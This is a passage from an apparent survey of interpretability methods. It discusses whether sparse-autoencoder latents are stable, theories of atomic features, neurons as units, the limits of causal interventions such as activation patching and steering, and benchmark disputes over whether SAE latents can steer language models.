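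Counting latents may also exaggerate the problem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 that differed only in seed. The average latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE, but most latents reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and deleting them damaged the reconstruction much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. They also occupied a similar region of the activation space in every SAE, even though the individual directions within it changed. This would be expected if the activations determine a plane, for example, but not which directions to use within it.

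Researchers can make SAEs agree more, but agreement alone doesn't prove anything. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changing the training method makes dictionaries from different seeds more alike, and that an earlier design, the archetypal SAE, appeared stable because every run had the same starting point. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Independent runs on unlimited data must be guaranteed to yield nearly the same directions and nearly the same latent activations on each input, apart from order and sign. The paper notes that real SAEs often fail to produce nearly matching activations even when their dictionaries look fairly stable.

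### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that all this variation is compatible with a single true set of features. They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* atomic directions from a fixed list of *M*, each with a non-negative strength. They prove that if two conditions hold, this list is the only efficient one.

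The condition on the directions is that for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every vector *v* with at most 2*K* non-zero entries,

$$\lVert A v \rVert_2 \geq \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2$$

where the columns of *A* are the atomic directions. In other words, no 2*K* of the directions are linearly dependent, or even close to it. The number is 2*K* because two codes with *K* active entries each can differ in up to 2*K* places. If such a difference added up to zero, both codes would produce the same activation, and no one could tell from the activation which was right.

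The inputs must be rich, meaning that for every set of *K* atoms, some inputs activate only atoms in that set, with strengths too varied to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. If *K* is 2, for instance, red and cube must occur together in many different proportions.

Peng and colleagues then consider rival dictionaries that also satisfy the condition on directions. A rival is efficient if it matches the atomic dictionary in size and sparsity, uses fewer active directions per input, or has fewer directions in total with fewer than 2*K* active at once. By the theorem, any efficient dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly is identical to the atomic dictionary, except for the order of its directions. A smaller dictionary could rebuild everything only by using at least twice as many directions on some inputs.

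The cubes and eggs violate these conditions. The property dictionary has two active directions per object, so the conditions require any four of its directions to be linearly independent. That is impossible in a plane, where even the red and blue directions are dependent because they add up to zero. Giving the network four dimensions, one for each property, could fix this, but the inputs would still not be rich. Every red cube is red and a cube at exactly strength 1, so all red cubes lie at one point. If redness could vary separately from cubeness, a single "red cube" direction could no longer rebuild them all, and the object dictionary would lose its advantage.

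The repaired example also shows that the theorem is limited to the best way to describe a set of activations and doesn't cover what the network does with them. With the strengths fixed, the *object* dictionary satisfies both conditions with *K* = 1. The property dictionary needs twice as many active directions, so it doesn't count as efficient. Under the theorem, the objects are then the atoms, even if the next layer reads only colour and shape.

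### Testing the atomic theory

Real SAEs are too small to contain every atom, and they never rebuild activations perfectly. Peng and colleagues have a second theorem for this case, which they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which atom *i* is active. A dictionary of size *m* closely approximates the atom if

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_{(j)}$$

where the sum covers all atoms after the *m* most common and *C* is a constant. This requires the right sparsity, a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, and data in which no atom occurs only in the company of another. As a guarantee it is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, it covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, which is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 times an unknown constant. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more.

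The principle predicts that larger SAEs should keep the common features of smaller ones. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had matches in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15%.

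These matches also use a threshold of 0.7, but chance can't explain them, because the cosine between two random directions in 3,072 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.018. A more serious worry is that "red" would match "red cube", so Peng and colleagues also compared when the latents fire. By that measure, 59.7% and 66.4% persisted. In the toy example, if all four objects are equally common, the firing of "red" and of "red cube" has a correlation of only 0.58, so this comparison would distinguish them.

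More surprisingly, the theory predicts that a general feature that has split should come back once the SAE is large enough. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that detect words starting with "a". The table shows, for each two-letter beginning, how many of the words the best latent detected.

| Latents in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
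| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents had taken over "ab", "ap" and "as". Their directions were mixtures, which Peng and colleagues call molecules. The "ab" latent, for example, combined 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" direction with 0.36 times its "a" direction. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. This suggests that splitting mostly results from forcing an SAE to use too few latents at once, and that researchers can fix it.

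This is a good answer to the claim that SAE features just become more and more specific with size. It answers Paulo and Belrose less well, because their SAEs were trained on the internal layers of language models, and the 30% figure comes from a dictionary 32 times larger than the one behind the 70%, with many more rare latents. Peng and colleagues say that internal activations are the natural next place to test the theory. They treat the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, without knowing whether an even larger SAE would break them up. All of these tests measure whether the same directions and firing patterns recur, not whether changing them would change what the model does.

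### Fidelity and distinguishability

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose two scores for judging whether any set of units qualifies as atoms. Fidelity is the share of the variance in the activations that the units rebuild. Stability, despite its name, has nothing to do with random seeds: it measures whether the units remain distinguishable from one another. The score is based on a condition that involves the largest overlap $\mu$ between any two units and the number *K* active at once:

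$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K - 1}$$

If this condition holds, no other combination of *K* units in the dictionary gives the same activation. The overlap must stay below 1/3 with two active units and below about 0.01 with 50. Hu and colleagues measure overlap with a version of the dot product adapted to the dictionary. The stability score is the largest quantile at which the condition holds, so a score of 100% means it holds even in the worst cases.

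The individual coordinates of an activation, which Hu and colleagues call neurons, have high fidelity but low stability. Among ordinary SAEs tested on Wikipedia text, the published ones for Gemma 2 2B reached about 76% fidelity and 67% stability, and one that keeps the 50 largest latents reached 89% fidelity and 39% stability. The best design gave each latent a learned threshold and let it add its direction with either a positive or a negative sign. It reached 97% fidelity and almost 100% stability. Across 40 combinations of data, model and SAE type, stability correlated at 0.71 with manual ratings of how monosemantic the units were.

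More than one dictionary can get a perfect result on both scores. If latents can be negative, the cubes and eggs need only two directions. These could be a colour axis and a shape axis, with both active on every object. They could also be the two diagonals, one for red cubes and blue eggs and the other for red eggs and blue cubes, with only one active on each object. Both pairs are perpendicular and rebuild every activation, so both score perfectly. The condition doesn't rule this out, because it ensures only that each activation has a single sparse code within a given dictionary.

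The condition can also be too strict. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that overlap between two directions matters only when both are active. They measure interference as the overlap times the average product of the two strengths, $(d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$. Red and blue point in opposite directions, so their overlap is as large as possible in magnitude, but their interference is zero because no object is both.

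Hu and colleagues also compared their atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts break concepts into basic units of meaning. Only about 1% of these units corresponded to a single atom, and most needed more than six. So even if a network has well-defined atoms, they may not be features that people have words for.

### Curved structures

Some properties don't seem to divide into separate features. Suppose a layer represents the time of year as a point on a circle with a radius of 1. Four directions, pointing up, down, left and right, rebuild every date exactly with at most two active. But an SAE could also place many directions around the circle and use only the nearest one. With 12 directions, roughly one for each month, the largest squared error is 0.067. With 52, one for each week, it is 0.004. More latents always reduce the error, and each would get a sensible label, but there is no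 reason to stop at any particular number. The choice of four directions is also arbitrary, because turning them all by the same angle would rebuild the circle equally well.

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a May 2026 research post by the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the approach with many directions "shattering" and the one with few shared directions "compact capture". SAEs did both on artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips, depending on how many latents could be active. On real networks, Goodfire found an intermediate pattern it calls "dilution", in which latents cover partly overlapping regions of different sizes. In one curved structure that represents temperature, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither label indicates that the latents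 belong to a single scale. Goodfire recovers such structures by grouping latents whose firing is statistically related and examining the space that each group spans.

Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atoms. If the strengths of several atoms rise and fall together in the right way, the activations trace out a curve, and small groups of their latents do recover curved arrangements of dates and colours. This shows that atoms *could* produce the curves. But the circle breaks the conditions of their uniqueness theorem in the same way as the cubes and eggs, because opposite directions cancel out. In such cases, it seems better to call the whole circle the feature and to treat the latents as ways of dividing it up.

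### Going back to neurons

Dictionaries may also be unnecessary. Researchers adopted them because, as Anthropic put it in 2023, the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Cammarata now argues that the evidence for this came from poorly designed networks and weak tools. When he first studied the image classifier InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. After he improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret.

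Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually starts responding to related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had combined unrelated features, and might train an SAE to separate them.

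Neurons have an advantage in the reconstruction test because they rebuild their own layer without error. They are also part of the network, so they don't depend on the seed or size of an SAE. They could also settle the case of the cubes and eggs, since the next layer's neurons would show that one reads colour and another reads shape. It is unclear whether neurons are sparse enough. Tigges and colleagues kept only 7.8% of neurons, but that was 320 in each layer, several times the number of latents that a typical SAE uses. The follow-up by inneratom-ai found higher shares in the Gemma 3 models, from 21.5% in the largest to 37.9% in the smallest. However, the SAE uses fewer latents only by leaving out part of the activation.

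In Part 1 of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap address two further objections. The first is that representations change from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers can't be interpreted in the same terms. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirm that one usually has to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact.

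The fixed vectors that neurons add to the model's running total form a kind of dictionary that the network has learned by itself. But they can't account for everything in the total, because the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also add to it.

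## Identifying a feature by the effects of changing it

A dictionary that rebuilds a layer's activity perfectly may divide it differently from how the next layer uses it, as the object dictionary did with the cubes and eggs. The control test takes the rest of the network into account, but what researchers can conclude from it depends on how they change the activity and what they compare the result with.

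### Four kinds of edit

Let *h* be the activation that a layer computes and *v* a direction of length 1.

| Intervention | Edited activation | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | $h + \alpha v$ | The edit is sufficient to produce the behaviour |
| Ablation | $h + (m - h \cdot v)\,v$, where *m* is zero or the average of $h \cdot v$ | This part of the activation is necessary for the behaviour |
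| Patching | $h + (h' \cdot v - h \cdot v)\,v$, where $h'$ comes from another input | This part carries a difference between the two inputs that affects the output |
| Interchange | The same edit as patching, but the researcher compares the result with an algorithm's output | This part plays the role of a variable in the algorithm |

Steering shows that a direction is sufficient to produce a behavior only on the prompts tested. Adding the direction of the "French text" latent can make English prompts continue in French even if the network never uses that direction when it writes French without steering.

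Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary, but it can miss features the network uses. Two latents might each be enough to keep the output French, so that deleting either one changes nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) also mentions backup components, which are normally inactive but switch on when a researcher ablates another component. The result also depends on whether the researcher replaces the feature's value with zero or with its average. If $h \cdot v$ varies between 4 and 6 on real inputs, setting it to 5 removes the information about the input, while setting it to 0 gives later layers a value outside the range they normally receive.

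An interchange intervention requires a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses. In the indirect object identification task, a language model completes sentences like "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is Anna. One algorithm for this records whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the other name. In "Tom and Anna met, and Tom gave a book to", the repeated name came first. If researchers copy that value into the run on the first sentence, the algorithm outputs the second name, Tom. The swap succeeds if the network also switches to Tom. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction to make such swaps succeed.

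### From control to existence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, observe that even researchers who find features by correlation, as with SAEs, often rely on interventions as the final test of whether the features are meaningful. In *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1997), the philosopher Ian Hacking similarly argues that the best evidence in physics that unobservable entities exist is that scientists regularly manipulate them to produce new phenomena and study other parts of nature.

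The London Review of Books' review of Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* describes how physicists looking for free quarks changed the electric charge on a tiny ball of niobium. A friend told Hacking that they sprayed it with positrons to raise the charge and with electrons to lower it, and Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

Applied to a network, the argument has four premises:

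1. Changing the unit changes the output as its label predicts.
2. Researchers would not find such a unit in a network that lacks the feature.
3. The change works through the mechanism that the network uses on ordinary inputs.
4. If people can manipulate something to produce predictable effects, it is real.

If all four premises hold, the network contains the feature. The first has to be tested by experiment, and it holds for some units but not others.

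Hacking's principle, the fourth premise, requires using an entity to study something else, not just manipulating it. His physicists understood positrons well enough to use them as tools for studying quarks. A researcher who adds a French direction and gets French has only confirmed the label. Using the direction to find out, say, which later components choose French words would be closer to Hacking's case. *Reference, Success and Entity Realism* quotes the claim that anti-realism "has less of a grip" once we turn from representation to intervention, but some philosophers object that Hacking's principle would count as real some entities that scientists now consider illusory.

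Directions also differ from positrons in that anyone can make one up. A researcher can add any vector to an activation, and many vectors will change the output somehow. The "French text" direction exists as a vector, and adding it has effects, but these facts don't settle whether the network uses it to represent French, something else, or nothing.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues for realism about features differently, since it may be unclear whether any direct test for their existence is available. It adapts the no-miracles argument, which holds that an explanation's success would be a miracle if the things it refers to were not real. On this view, a single steering experiment is weaker evidence that a feature is real than the success of the whole explanation that includes it.

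### Pathways the network does not normally use

Makelov and colleagues built a small network to show how a patch can produce the expected output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The network takes a number *a*, computes the activation (*a*, 0, *a*), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output equals the input. The third entry carries the signal. The first is causally disconnected, because changing it never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input but changing it would change the output.

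Now take the direction halfway between the disconnected entry and the dormant one, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and patch from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 1:

$$h = (1, 0, 1), \qquad h' = (5, 0, 5), \qquad h' \cdot v - h \cdot v = \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$$h + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction carried the input. But the third entry, which normally carries the input, is still 1. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the first entry, which doesn't affect the output, and writes it into the second, which does.

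Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they looked for it in the language model GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to find a direction among the MLP neurons of layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to the task. For comparison, they found another direction in the model's running total after that layer. They measured how much each patch reduced the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the log odds favor the wrong name on average.

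| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The DAS direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the layer has a far larger effect than patching the whole layer, which would be strange if the layer normally carried the signal. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. The layer's output weights map at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions to zero, so its activations can differ between inputs in many ways that normally have no effect.

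Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument is that real inputs make activations vary partly in directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually overlap with ignored ones. In the tiny network, for example, the direction of the third entry, (0, 0, 1), overlaps with (0, −1, 2), and moving the activation along (0, −1, 2) leaves the output unchanged because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. A direction is therefore not necessarily spurious if it loses some of its effect when researchers remove the ignored part.

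Wu and colleagues calculate that the third entry would keep only 20% of its effect under this test, but that figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the vector shorter than 1. The patching formula requires rescaling it to length 1. With that rescaling, both the third entry and the "illusory" direction keep their full effect, so the test doesn't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles in their example depend on the choice of axes, and that rotating the hidden layer would make the "illusory" direction the faithful one. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the running total.

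Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because they think a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers captures very little. The model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and reducing the logarithm of those odds by 46.7% still leaves them at about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three shifts of this size would change it.

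Both groups accept that the edit can activate a route that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues would count this as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. That may be reasonable, but the argument from control to existence needs the edit to work through the ordinary mechanism. The direction in the running total has better support. Wu and colleagues reproduced its success, with an interchange accuracy of 70%. Makelov and colleagues also derived a direction from what later attention heads respond to, without training it on swaps, and patching along it reduced the preference by 111.5%.

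### Maps that can match any algorithm

Researchers can extend DAS beyond fixed directions by transforming the activation with an invertible map, swapping some of the resulting numbers between two runs, and transforming the result back. If the map is a rotation, this is patching along directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that no two inputs produce the same activation and that each possible output has an activation that produces it.

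These two assumptions explain why the result holds. Since each input leaves a unique activation, the map can work like a lookup table that identifies the input and gives the value the algorithm's variable would have. After the swap, the reverse map can look up the algorithm's answer and choose an activation that makes the network give it. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, a successful swap shows very little about how the network computes.

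Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models for the indirect object task. With an eight-layer non-linear map, interchange accuracy was nearly perfect throughout the training of a 410-million-parameter model, even when its weights were still random. The model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these early stages, and the result for untrained networks is an experimental finding. This finding contradicts the premise that researchers would not find such a unit in a network that lacks the feature.

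Restricting the map restores some of the test's value. A linear map tests whether the variable lies along fixed directions, and in the same experiment linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. But this test assumes that the network represents the variable linearly, so if it fails, the variable may be absent or stored in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

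Another precaution is to repeat the test where there is nothing to find. Mechanistic Validity, an online guide to evaluating interpretability research, recommends reporting every interchange accuracy with two baselines, one from random vectors and one from an untrained copy of the network. In its hypothetical example, a score of 0.48 is only 0.10 above the random-vector baseline and 0.15 above the untrained-network baseline. These baselines serve the same purpose for interventions as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do for probes. Testing on new material also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map had low accuracy, as a lookup table would.

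This objection applies less to steering with an SAE latent, because the SAE learns its directions without information about the behaviour that researchers later test. The problem returns if researchers try thousands of latents and report only the one that steers best.

### Edits outside the natural range

An edit can also bypass the ordinary mechanism by pushing activations to values that no real input produces. Grant and colleagues point to experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. They also found that three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and DAS. Even copying a value from one natural activation into another can do this. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate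 of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), outside the disc.

This is often harmless, for example when the activation moves only in directions that later layers ignore. To show how it can mislead, Grant and colleagues constructed a network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has two units that detect A, and a third that computes

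$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The third unit is zero on all four activations. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5 and the network answers A, although both units that normally detect A remain at zero. The same edit also makes the network answer A on the other B activation, but through one of the normal units. A researcher who looked only at the answers would see two successes and could not tell that different units produced them.

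Such edits can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the edited input sometimes leads to a third class, C, in contexts that wouldn't normally produce it. Grant and colleagues recommend testing an edit in varied contexts and reporting how far it moves activations from their natural distribution. They also added a penalty to DAS for moving too far from natural activations that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. They caution that this makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

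A more ambitious solution is to follow the curved paths that natural activations take. Suppose a layer represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Halfway along a straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre, where there are no days. Moving around the circle instead takes the activation through Tuesday and Wednesday.

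Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the model's activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they replaced the model's activation with successive points on either the curve or a straight line. Probability moved from each day to the next along the curve, but on the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any day.

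The experiment also covered months, letters and ages. Across the four tasks, outputs along the line deviated on average 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs as those along the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues then searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths resembled the curve more than the straight line, but the fit varied. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the weekday paths scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line, while the age paths scored 0.47, compared with 0.24. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also found that steering along a curve kept a model's predictions closer to the intended distribution than steering in a straight line.

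Days and ages are favourable cases because they have a known order and researchers can easily collect activations for each value. The path from English to French is less clear. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) proposes learning the curved surface from activations without labels, which might eventually extend the method to such cases.

Limiting edits to activations that real inputs produce also has a drawback. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, those activations have the form (*a*, 0, *a*). Changing *a* from 1 to 5 leaves the dormant second entry at 0, so the illusion can't arise. But the first and third entries change together, so the result doesn't show which of them carries the signal. To find out, a researcher has to change one without the other, which no real input does.

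### What the result applies to

A successful control test gives researchers a handle on the network's behaviour under a particular edit, at a particular strength, on particular inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this explicit by writing the score as an average,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and *Y* is a score between 0 and 1. For the "French text" latent, $\mathcal{D}$ might be English news articles, $\Pi$ might always add eight times the decoder direction at one layer, and *Y* might be 1 if the continuation is French and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.9 would then say nothing about poems, or about adding twice the direction.

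Asiaee uses a standard bound under which estimating such a score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 randomly chosen tests. The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance, rather than stopping when the results look good.

Joshi and colleagues apply similar limits to edits that change how often a model refuses harmful requests. A successful edit is evidence that intervening at that point changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will still work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

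## When the tests disagree about the same unit, and why

A description test and a control test can disagree completely about the same SAE latent. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, a latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", but amplifying it moderately doesn't make the model write "primary". A latent in layer 22 fires most strongly on words other than "hair", but amplifying it makes the model write about a girl whose hair is a mess.

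### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe both latents in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They devised one score for what a latent responds to and another for what it does. Both scores use the tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes. They find these tokens with the logit lens, which treats the direction as if it were the model's final activation and computes how much it would favour each token in the vocabulary. Let *L* be the 20 most favoured tokens.

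For the input score, Arad and colleagues take 20 to 100 sentences in which the latent fires strongly and pick out the token in each where it fires most. If *T* is the collection of these tokens, the score is the share of *T* that also belongs to *L*:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthen the latent by ten times the activation of the most active latent. Then they find the token from *L* that the model ranks highest. If this token has probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of size |*V*|, then

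$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

For any token with a substantial probability, the factor in brackets is almost 1, so the output score is roughly the increase in probability. The "primary" latent has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" latent has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, so strengthening it gives some form of the word "hair" a probability of about 81%.

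Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, latents tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reverses, and in the layers between, both scores are low. A scatter plot shows most latents close to one axis and only a few with high scores on both, though the paper gives no percentage.

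This does not necessarily mean that latents with clear inputs rarely have clear outputs, because the input score measures whether a latent fires on the same tokens it promotes. A latent that fires on "New" and promotes "York" would have an input score of 0, even if we could describe both its inputs and its outputs perfectly. Latents that fire on a word and also promote it should be rare, because language models predict the next word, which is seldom the same as the current one.

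The "primary" latent fits this explanation. With strong amplification, the model writes "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". At medium strength it writes about a teacher, which Arad and colleagues count as no effect. One would predict these effects if the label means "the current word is *primary*", and they look like a failure only if it means "write *primary*". Even the few latents with two high scores often behave this way. One with the top token "contact" makes the model write "lenses", and one for "mission" makes it write "statement". They get high output scores because "lenses" and "statement" happen to be among their 20 promoted tokens.

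### The dispute about steering

Researchers have usually chosen latents for steering by looking at what activates them. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares SAEs with other ways of detecting a concept and making a model write about it. They took 500 labelled latents from each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B.

For the detection test, language models wrote some texts that involved the concept and some that didn't, including texts that used a related word in a different sense. A method scores 1 if it always rates texts with the concept above texts without it, and 0.5 if it guesses. For the steering test, a judge model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean.

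| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
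| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Linear probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts and among the worst at steering. The difference between averages, computed from the same training texts and layers, matched the probes at detection but scored more than twice as high on steering. When SAE latents were chosen for how well they detected concepts, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering did not improve. Success at detection therefore does not predict success at steering, although a single direction can do fairly well at both, as ReFT-r1 did.

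The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because even a classifier that only counts words could tell these texts apart, with a score of 0.914. The SAEs' score of 0.695 shows that many latents did not detect the concept in their label. When a latent doesn't detect a concept, its failure to steer toward that concept is no evidence that a unit can detect a concept without being able to steer toward it. Wu, Arora and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the automatically written labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

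Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had used the wrong latents. They repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score was 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench had reported. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their own run without selection scored 0.293 and 0.387, so selection improved steering by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. They suggest that their unselected scores may differ from AxBench's because they drew different instructions or because the judge model's ratings are unstable. The averages after selection also leave out every concept whose latent failed the threshold, whereas the other methods were tested on all 500. Prompting still scored about 1.07 in both layers.

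In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels as well. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched latents with the tags users gave the posts, such as "baseball". A latent matched a tag well if it fired often in posts with the tag and rarely in posts without it, with false alarms counting most heavily against a match. They dropped rare tags, dropped latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

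With the new labels, latents from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but worse than prompting. They scored nearly as high as prompting on including the concept, so most of the remaining difference must come from fluency or following instructions. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering as "controlled damage" to the model. The comparison with LoRA somewhat favors SAEs, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and the forum tags were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them.

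Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that latents chosen without the output-score filter steered almost as well. A good match between a tag and a latent's firing was mostly enough to pick out latents that steer well. When they gave the matched latents their old labels back, the latents still steered better than randomly chosen ones. So their method both found better latents and described them better.

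These replies change the assessment of SAEs more than that of individual latents. AxBench reported a low average, but a minority of latents steer well, and researchers can find them. Selecting them doesn't make any latent steer better, though. In another experiment by Arad and colleagues, an output-score threshold of only 0.01 excluded about 60% of latents. Those latents hardly increase the probability of the tokens their directions are supposed to promote, no matter how accurately a label describes when they fire. Relabeling can show that a latent was better than it seemed, but only if the old label was wrong.

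### Interpretability and steering across whole SAEs

If interpretable latents were generally good for steering, SAEs with better label scores should steer better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this on 90 SAEs of five designs and six sparsity levels, for three language models. The researchers compared each SAE's average label score with its average AxBench steering score.

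They measured the relationship with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if both scores put the SAEs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. It was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token. It was slightly negative among those with 520 or 820, but each of these groups has only 15 SAEs, so the negative values could easily be due to chance.

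The study compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't establish whether the more interpretable latents *within* an SAE steer better. Some SAEs may be better than others in every respect, which would make the correlation positive even if the most interpretable latents in each SAE were the worst for steering.

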